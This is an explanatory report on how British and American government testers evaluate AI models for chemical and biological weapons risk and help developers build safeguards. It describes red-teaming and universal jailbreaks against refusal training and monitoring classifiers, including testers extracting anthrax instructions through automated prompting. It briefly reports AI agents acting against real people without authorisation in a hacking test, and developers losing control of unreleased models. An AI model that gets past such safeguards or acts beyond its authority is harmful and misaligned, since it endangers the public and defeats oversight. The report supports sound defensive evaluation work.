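# Government AI safety institutes and national laboratories in chemical and biological model testing

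## The government testers, their tests and what counts as a safeguard

Since 2023 the British and American governments have tested artificial intelligence (AI) models, often before their public release, to see whether they could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. This testing may have helped to produce safeguards, or it may have produced only information that the developers (the companies that train and release the models) then acted on. Another view is that such testers should be producing information for government.

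Most of the models are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A biologist can ask one to plan an experiment or work out why one failed. The same help could serve an untrained person with bad intentions, so governments test the models. In Britain, one institute does the testing. In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department shares it with the Energy Department's national laboratories, and a taskforce links them to the rest of the government.

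### The British institute

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea came from a meeting earlier in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of progress surprised even them. The government renamed the institute in February 2025. *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice of the change from the industry body ADS, has a list of risks that begins with the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons.

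The AI Security Institute describes its purpose as understanding the risks of advanced AI and their solutions, "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". In the same description, it lists testing models before release and working with companies to make them safer. It does not say whether informing governments or improving models takes priority.

UK AISI has no regulatory power. It depends on developers to give it access, and its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was then interim director. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who used that title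 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Published figures for UK AISI's budget differ. The New York Times reported £360 million of government money, without saying what period this covered. The department's research plans (DSIT, 2025) include £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. That is £306 million over five years, so the newspaper's figure may include earlier spending. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This and the £240 million planned from 2026/27 onwards also happen to total £360 million, but the newspaper had printed its figure five months earlier. The safer figure for comparing the two countries is £60 million a year, which pays for all of UK AISI's work, including its large programme on hacking,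 and not only chemistry and biology.

### The American bodies

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) also dates from November 2023. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following the president's decision to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official use. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) covered that decision.

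Under the Trump administration, the centre has been the government's main point of contact for companies that want their commercial models tested. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It expected its agreements with developers to drive "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do.

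Two other sources support the New York Times figure of about $10 million for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to that amount for the fiscal year. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by members of the House, gives the same number as part of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, UK AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times as much. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient, proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal.

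The centre has also been unstable. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, while others expect a centre closer to the president to gain standing and money. Outsiders can now see less of the centre's work, though its partners still publish some of it. In October Scale AI released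 DualChem, a set of chemistry tests meant to help agencies judge a model's risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the centre.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have scientists who are cleared to see classified information about weapons, and wet labs, where people handle real biological or chemical materials. Contractors run most of the laboratories, and several, including Los Alamos, grew out of the nuclear weapons programme. They came to AI testing through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order tasked them with helping to evaluate the capabilities of the most advanced models, including in biology, according to OpenAI's (2024) announcement of a joint study with Los Alamos. Los Alamos formed an AI Risks Technical Assessment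 Group to lead its part of the work.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. US AISI had already set up another channel in November 2024, the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Defense Department and other agencies. TRAINS is a group of experts rather than a laboratory, and its members can take part in the centre's evaluations and give feedback on them. It was still active when NIST announced the 2026 agreements.

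The main dates follow. Several of the British ones come from *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of its publications.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs the executive order that brings the national laboratories into AI testing |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce their AI Safety Institutes |
| February 2024 | UK AISI announces that it has begun testing models before release |
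| April 2024 | The two institutes agree to test models jointly and to share access to them |
| July 2024 | OpenAI and Los Alamos announce a study of AI help with laboratory work |
| August 2024 | US AISI signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November 2024 | The two institutes publish their first joint pre-deployment test, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; US AISI founds TRAINS |
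| December 2024 | They publish a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute in Britain becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AISI becomes CAISI |
| May 2026 | CAISI signs agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; UK AISI announces a partnership with Microsoft on the same day |
| October 2026 | CAISI is now CAISSI; the British government promises UK AISI £120 million more and announces a separate AI Biosecurity Lab |

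### Four kinds of test

Testers run capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and safeguard tests, which measure how well its protections hold. Question sets, tasks with software tools and uplift studies are usually capability tests. For capability tests, developers often provide a version of the model with its protections reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. In safeguard tests, testers leave the protections on and try to get past them.

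Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the institute's first two years and more than 30 models, describes two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology. Each has over 280 open-ended questions about experimental design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. A harmless question of this type might describe a student who is copying DNA and finds copies even in the control tube, where no DNA was added. The model would have to suggest contamination and a way to trace it. People with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, so a model can outscore the experts and still get many answers wrong.

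In a longer version of this test, the model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Other language models grade the protocol from 1 to 10 against a list of requirements, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing.

In the second kind of test, the model works with software tools such as web search and programs for handling genetic data. UK AISI gives the example of designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. A harmless plasmid might make bacteria glow green. The model has to find the right DNA sequences in an online database, join them in the right order and save the result in the right format. In the easy variant, UK AISI gives the model the database keys for the sequences. In the hard variant, the model must first work out which sequences it needs. Comparing results from the two helps show whether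 a model fails because it cannot search the database or because it cannot identify the sequences it needs.

A human uplift study compares how well two groups of people do a task, one with an AI model and the other with the internet alone. Uplift is how much better the first group does. The task might be to grow harmless cells in a dish and keep them alive, which is close to what OpenAI and Los Alamos planned.

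The same uplift result can sound larger or smaller depending on which measure a study uses. If 20 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 40 of 100 succeed with a model, the success rate has risen by 20 percentage points, or doubled. The odds, which are successes divided by failures, have gone from 20/80 to 40/60, an increase by a factor of about 2.7. UK AISI has published uplift as a ratio of odds, which sounds the largest of the three.

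In safeguard tests, experts act as attackers. A New York Times reporter watched four of UK AISI's testers ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused, but eventually complied after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. A method that gets past a model's protections is called a jailbreak, and one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests is a universal jailbreak. UK AISI usually measures how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. This shows how hard the protections are to beat, but not, by itself, how much danger follows. UK AISI notes that an answer the model should have refused to give may still be wrong or beyond a novice's ability to use.

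### Why chemistry and biology are harder to test than hacking

A hacking test can closely resemble a real attack. UK AISI builds networks of computers that imitate a target and hides short pieces of text, called flags, along the route an attacker would take. If the model retrieves a flag, it has completed that stage of the attack. Testers therefore don't have to judge whether the attack would have worked, and they can quickly repeat the test. But in 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A properly sealed network still lets testers observe a complete attack without harming anyone.

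The last part of making a biological or chemical weapon is physical work. A real trial of that work needs a laboratory, materials, supervisors and participants, and it can take weeks. It also produces few results for the money, because each participant can come to the task fresh only once. If testers ran a trial to completion, a participant who succeeded would have made something dangerous.

Testers therefore avoid the dangerous task and either grade written instructions or use a proxy task, a harmless one that needs similar skills. Either way, someone has to judge how much the result shows about the dangerous task. OpenAI gave the example of mass spectrometry, a way of identifying a substance by weighing its molecules. A person may know that the step is necessary, and may even be able to write out how to do it, without being able to do it properly on a real sample. A written test doesn't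 detect this lack of skill, and a proxy task detects only some of it. Testers who use a proxy must also argue that the harmless task is about as hard as the harmful one, and nobody can run the experiment needed to confirm that.

UK AISI has carried out selected AI-written protocols in a wet lab to check whether those that score well on paper also work. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is sensible because a detailed test of weapons knowledge would reveal some of that knowledge. But without those details, outside scientists often cannot check the tasks' difficulty or grading.

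### From a finding to a safeguard

A finding is information that testers get from a test and report, and it can protect people only if someone acts on it. Examples are "the model outscored the experts on troubleshooting questions" and "it took seven hours to get past the filter".

A safeguard is anything that directly makes harmful use harder. The AI Security Institute uses the word more narrowly, for technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. A company can train the model to refuse, add a classifier (a separate program that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous content), or watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. The wider definition also covers decisions about access, such as offering a model only to vetted users or holding it back from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026 because of the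 model's hacking ability.

By this definition, a set of test questions, a risk rating and a letter advising a company to tighten its filter are not safeguards. If a company trains a classifier on attacks that government testers discovered, the classifier is the safeguard and the attacks are part of the finding. Some useful findings lead to no safeguard. For example, a test may show that a model adds little to what is already on the internet, so the company can reasonably leave its protections as they are.

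Where a test does lead to a safeguard, it takes five steps.

1. Testers run a test. They need the model for this, and for a capability test they often need a version with weaker protections. Because testing is voluntary in both countries, an unreleased model comes to them only if the developer agrees.
2. The test yields a finding. Some findings are easier to use than others. A developer can work directly on "this type of prompt gets past the classifier". "This model knows more biology than the last one" may justify stronger protections, but it does not tell the developer which ones.
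3. Someone tells the developer, preferably while there is still time to act before release.
4. The developer changes something. With a model that runs on its own computers, it can do this even after release. It cannot do so with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because it no longer controls the copies.
5. Someone checks that the change works. Repeating the old attack is the minimum. A good check also tries new attacks, since a repair may block one form of words and miss the next. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's team of attackers, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". A report from the company is weaker evidence than a second test by someone else.

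Even a case with all five steps may not show that the government test caused the safeguard. Developers test their own models and hire outside experts, so a company may already have known about the weakness or planned the change. The evidence is stronger when the company says it made the change because of the government's finding, or when the testers attack the same system before and after the change and publish both results. Findings can also go to ministers and security agencies without leading to any change in the model. Such a test has produced no safeguard, but anyone who thinks it was meant to inform government would want to know what officials did next.

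## The case that government testers helped produce safeguards

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how government testers had attacked their models' safeguards and what the companies had changed in response. These accounts are the main evidence for the view that UK AISI and CAISI helped produce safeguards.

The argument for this view depends on repeated testing. If a tester attacks a safeguard and the developer repairs it, and they do this several times, the safeguard ends up different from the one the developer would have built alone, so the tester has helped make it.

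All four organisations have said something close to this. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, posted a day after the companies' accounts, describes the work's purpose as "twofold", helping governments to understand the risks and helping developers to strengthen their systems. Its trends report calls working with developers to find and fix weaknesses "a key aspect" of the institute's work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the American centre's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". Anthropic wrote that the testers had "materially improved the security of our systems", and OpenAI described "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards. According to NIST, the American institute already planned to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements when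 it signed its first agreements with them in August 2024.

The same division of labour is normal in computer security, where outsiders report flaws in software and the makers repair them. In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI suggested that paying people to report ways around AI safeguards could help in the same way that reporting flaws makes ordinary software more secure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

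### OpenAI's account

UK AISI began trying to bypass OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI treated both as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and called the decision precautionary, but the label meant adding protections.

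OpenAI described those protections in ChatGPT agent's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to explain its tests and risks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out anything to do with biology and passed it to a second, more thorough model, the monitor, which determined whether the user should see it. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for accounts to ban. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 84% of the content it should have flagged, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

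The testers saw far more than a customer would. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models with some protections removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the monitor's written reasoning about the conversations it was checking.

OpenAI also switched off individual layers so that UK AISI could examine the others separately, and it switched off the system that bans accounts.

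Four rounds of attack and repair preceded the release of ChatGPT agent. The government testers started on an older model, o3, with an earlier version of the protections. They found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.

GPT-5 followed within weeks. UK AISI found several ways past the model's trained refusals, but in most cases the monitor flagged the resulting content. One attack got past every layer. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that this attack "is being patched", so it had apparently not finished the fix when it released the model. The company added that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

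In September OpenAI said it had received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses over the whole period. It did not say whether the seven universal attacks were among them. The two teams had met about once a week. Some reports led to engineering fixes in the product, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of its classifiers. UK AISI also tested the complete product as a user would encounter it and found configuration faults that let content through unchecked. OpenAI corrected these faults.

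OpenAI's use of UK AISI's attacks supports the case better than the totals do. UK AISI had found, by hand and with automated methods, a set of universal jailbreaks that worked against the monitoring. OpenAI used this set to improve the monitoring and to measure whether it had improved. The testers' attacks therefore helped OpenAI build the safeguard, which is a larger contribution than a list of faults.

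OpenAI reports that it fixed two computer security flaws in ChatGPT agent within one business day. CAISI had discovered that an attacker could, in some circumstances, take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. This is a good example of government testing leading to a quick repair, but OpenAI gives no repair time for any biological weakness. CAISI also had access to prototypes of the biological safeguards, but the September account credits UK AISI with finding every biological weakness it describes.

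### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work and is less exact. It is about Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. It does not mention biology, but UK AISI names these classifiers as an example of the added monitoring that preceded recent progress against biological misuse.

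Both government bodies tested several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and they kept their access afterwards. Anthropic gave them models with protection ranging from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also shared safeguard design documents, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed rules on forbidden content and the classifiers' scores for each attempted attack. The teams were in contact every day during the busiest periods.

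Anthropic describes five kinds of weakness. It patched one directly and improved its detection and filtering to address two others, which involved disguising harmful content. The testers had also built an automated system that improved a weak attack until it became a universal jailbreak, and in September Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its safeguards.

In the last and most important case, the testers developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak. Anthropic decided that a patch would not be enough, so it restructured the architecture of its safeguards to address the underlying class of weakness. If that description is right, the testers affected the design itself, and it is hard to see them as inspectors of a finished product. They also commented on Anthropic's wider reasoning, including what evidence it needed for its assumptions about attackers and how quickly it could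 respond after a release.

But Anthropic does not say how many weaknesses the testers found or how long repairs took. It refers throughout to "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to test it), so readers cannot tell which discoveries were British and which were American. This is a serious omission for anyone deciding whether £60 million a year or $10 million a year has bought better safeguards.

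### Whether anyone tested the repairs

This view depends on retesting, and the public evidence that fixes were retested is weaker than the evidence that they were made. OpenAI describes a loop in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the testing began again. That implies retests, but OpenAI has not published the result of each one. In July it had patched the seven universal attacks and still planned to share the updated system for further testing. In September it gave no separate result for the attack that had beaten every layer of GPT-5's safeguards.

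It did report UK AISI's overall judgement that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the work, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many flags. This is the best evidence that the repairs held, because it comes from the people who had tried to defeat them. Figures for the same system before and after the repairs would make the evidence stronger.

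In its trends report, UK AISI compared the safeguards of two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's protections against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's protections took more than seven hours and a new attack. UK AISI does not say whether both came from one developer or whether the second was a repaired version of the first. It attributes the progress to better safety training, extra monitoring, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and repair them quickly. Outside testers deserve some of the credit for finding and repairing jailbreaks, though nobody has worked out how much. UK AISI still found a universal jailbreak in both systems, as it had in every system it had tested.

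In at least one case, a government body tested safeguards before and after a change, though the case concerned hacking. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports Anthropic's statement that CAISI tested the old and new protections on Claude Fable 5 and considered both extraordinarily strong. Even in this case, the published verdict does not show how much the change improved the protections.

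UK AISI has also tried to help developers do this work themselves. In February 2025 the AI Security Institute published principles and a template of questions for companies that test their own safeguards. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* followed in May, with a worked example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It goes roughly like this:

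1. The developer has people attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them.
2. It puts that estimate into a model of how far the extra effort would deter or delay real misuse, along with what is known about the AI's abilities and the likely attackers.
3. It compares the resulting risk with a limit set in advance.
4. After release it keeps watching for new attacks, for instance by paying people to report them. If the risk goes over the limit, it improves the safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

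This method would give developers a reason to act on a test result, and it could help with models that UK AISI never sees. But UK AISI and its collaborators wrote the example for a hypothetical developer, so it is an offer of help rather than evidence that a company has used the method.

### The nuclear classifier

OpenAI and Anthropic designed the protections that government testers attacked in these accounts. In one other case, a government agency helped decide what the safeguard should detect. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons together with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and the department's national laboratories.

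In April 2024, the NNSA began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information, and it later tested a newer model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, Anthropic and the agency began to build a safeguard based on what they had learned.

The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it without the agency revealing secrets or the company revealing its users' conversations, they used invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts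 through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

In this test the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. If every error was a missed weapons query, then nearly three quarters of the 300 prompts must have been weapons queries, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% or 4%.

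That matters because the balance is reversed in real traffic, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about ten of every eleven flags would be false. So the 96% in the headlines is a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use.

Anthropic uses the classifier experimentally to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic. The company reports that the classifier worked well and caught test prompts from its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The classifier also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier therefore counts as a safeguard, although Anthropic has not published figures for its accuracy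 on real conversations.

Some critics doubt that there was anything to guard. *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) reported on the project, and the AI Now Institute has published a passage on the view of its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets during training, a classifier to stop it revealing them is pointless. Her argument challenges the safeguard's value, but not the NNSA's part in making it. It would also be weaker in biology, where much of the worrying knowledge is in published papers. Experts whom OpenAI hired to examine ChatGPT agent found that it could effectively combine published work on modifying biological threats, though they did not think it gave significant help in designing new ones.

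However, the openness of biology also makes the nuclear case a weaker precedent. The NNSA's list would have been very hard to replace because a company cannot hire people to tell it nuclear secrets. Companies can hire biologists, and OpenAI found 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety for ChatGPT agent alone. Government scientists may still know things about biological weapons that these testers do not, but the gap is probably smaller than it is for nuclear weapons.

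Anthropic said that other areas of national security could copy the arrangement, and it planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. So far, there appears to be no chemical or biological classifier for which a state body supplied the criteria and checked the results. Anthropic's plan for stronger safeguards lists real-time classifiers that the company implements itself, and the government's role has been to attack such classifiers. UK AISI's 2026 study of removing dangerous data from the training of biological AI tools is closer to designing a safeguard, but it concerns a method other than classifiers.

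### The companies' interest in the story, and their part in the work

Anthropic and OpenAI, which tell these stories, both benefit if officials believe that voluntary cooperation works. Anthropic sells Claude to the US government. *Partnerships*, its list of partnership announcements, includes an October 2026 agreement that gives government partners a 40% discount and a promise of $150 million for the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme. Anthropic has also cited the nuclear classifier as a past project while seeking to expand its work with the Energy Department. OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen CAISI and put the federal government in charge of testing the most advanced models, as part of a single national system of rules.

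The testers have an interest too, because they depend on developers for access and results help them justify their budgets. The four favourable statements also provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. The UK AISI and NIST posts refer readers to the companies' accounts for details, so almost everything specific comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

This is a good reason to distrust words like "meaningful" and "materially", but a weaker reason to distrust the companies' accounts of particular failures. OpenAI admitted that seven universal attacks had worked on early versions of a product it was about to sell, and that a universal attack had beaten every protection on its most prominent model of the year. Anthropic admitted that it had to restructure its safeguards. A company that only wanted to look good could have left out these details, though either company could also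 have left out worse ones without anyone outside knowing.

The other half of the objection is that the companies built the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's engineers wrote the patches, retrained the classifiers and ran them on OpenAI's computers. UK AISI could not have changed any of the code. Even in the nuclear case, where the government's contribution was largest, Anthropic built the classifier and decided how much traffic it would monitor.

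Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that a developer cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. OpenAI had the skill to close the last hole in GPT-5 but had not done so when UK AISI found it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. If so, developers often lack knowledge of the flaw rather than the ability to fix it, and whoever supplies that knowledge has helped produce the safeguard. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which searches for such weaknesses, so he too has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible.

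The reply holds only if nobody else would have told the developer in time. There is some evidence on this for GPT-5. FAR.AI spent 80 hours attacking the model and 19 contracted biologists spent about 380 hours, but neither group found an attack that beat every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. UK AISI found one, so the government testers appear to have found something that private testers had missed.

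The comparison isn't fair to the private testers, though. UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the internal policy, and it did not have to worry about losing its account. With the same access, FAR.AI might have found the same attack. The episode does show that a skilled team with deep access found a vulnerability that others had not, and that OpenAI gave a government body this access in 2025. Anthropic says it did the same because governments have expertise in intelligence and national security that companies lack. Neither company has said whether it would give a private firm as much access.

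OpenAI points out that some of these failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to find without the testers' special access, so fixing them may have prevented less harm than the number of reports suggests. The failures could still have become easier to find. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which had previously taken its experts many hours.

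## The case that they produced information and developers did the rest

When UK AISI found an attack that beat every layer of GPT-5's protections, it could only tell OpenAI, which apparently released the model before it had finished the repair. On a sceptical view of government testing, the whole system works this way. The tester writes a report, and the developer decides whether to hand over a model, which version, how long before release, and how to respond to the results.

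Whether testing leads to a safeguard depends on what the developer wants. If the developer is willing to fix what the testers find, its own engineers make the safeguard, and the government's finding is one useful input among several. The testers cannot compel a developer that is unwilling because the repair would delay a launch or annoy customers, so in that case there is no safeguard.

The first half of this argument is weaker, since even a willing developer has to learn of a flaw from someone. The second half is harder to answer, because the public most needs protection when a company would rather not act. A government could also stop a release, a safeguard that requires no engineering, but UK AISI and its American counterpart have never had that power.

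Several groups have made similar arguments, mostly about advanced AI in general rather than chemistry or biology. In a September letter to US Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups called the companies' voluntary transparency commitments a step forward, but wrote that these commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, so neither the public nor Congress could tell what the models can do or whether companies keep their promises. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

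FAR.AI signed the letter. Its head, Adam Gleave, has also argued that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The two positions are compatible because it may be unwise to let a company decide whether anyone tests its models, even if it can act on the findings.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related point that nobody should accept AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), compares the American AI centre with the country's road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The AI centre can run tests but cannot prescribe anything.

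### The terms of the agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with US AISI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to give the companies feedback, with help from UK AISI.

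The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). In its announcement, NIST did not say how long before release a company should share a model, whether the model's protections would be on or off, or what would happen if testers found something alarming. It mentioned no penalty for a company that stopped sharing its models. Such a company would probably have faced some embarrassment and a cooler relationship with the government.

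On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The earlier partnerships had new terms by then, to match the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST gave more detail than in 2024:

- CAISI tests models before the public can use them and assesses them again afterwards.
- Developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards.

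- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
- The wording is flexible, so that the parties can respond quickly as AI advances.

"Frequently" describes a habit. NIST did not say that the agreements require developers to remove protections, and it promised no publication of results.

In a classified setting, government scientists can ask questions that would themselves reveal weapons secrets. The findings can inform officials, but engineers without security clearances cannot read them or use them to build safeguards. Somebody has to write a version these engineers can read, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did with its list of nuclear indicators for Anthropic. NIST did not explain who would do this for chemistry or biology.

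NIST's stated aims also changed slightly. In 2024 it described feedback on safety and research on methods to mitigate risks. In 2026 it listed voluntary improvements alongside a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and the international competition in AI. A press release is weak evidence of what testers do, but the newer wording fits a body that gathers information.

### How many results are public

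By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not say how many dealt with chemistry or biology. At least two of CAISI's tests have public results on biology, in the joint reports with UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from late 2024. Those two make up about a twentieth of the total, if NIST counted them. Some of the other evaluations may also have covered biology, and others probably concerned only hacking, so outsiders cannot tell how many biological findings CAISI has kept private.

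Some findings may be too dangerous to publish in detail, but a short public statement would carry much less risk. CAISI could say that it tested a model for biological risk, when it reported a weakness, and whether the developer had fixed it by release. Outsiders could then check the sceptics' central claim, that developers act on findings only when it suits them.

Publication is also the main way a body with no legal power can put pressure on a company, because a developer may fix a flaw to avoid a bad report. CAISI lost most of that influence when it stopped publishing. UK AISI still publishes, but it often leaves out the names of the systems it tested, which gives their developers little to be embarrassed about. Its trends report, for example, compared two systems' protections against biological misuse without naming either system.

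### How Washington stopped one release and narrowed another

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from June 2026, when the US government interfered with releases. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit powerful models for review 30 days before launch. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government used a different power ten days later.

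On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the government put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change.

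So the government could take a model off the market within hours, and the developer did not choose the response. This is an exception, but it doesn't show that the testers had power. By Anthropic's account, the order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. CAISI became involved later, when it tested the old and new protections. The case also concerned hacking rather than chemical or biological risks, and the Commerce Department, not CAISI, controls exports.

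The order did lead to a new safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic doubts that the classifier prevented much harm, because in its own tests every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down a flaw over which it had just lost its two best products, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

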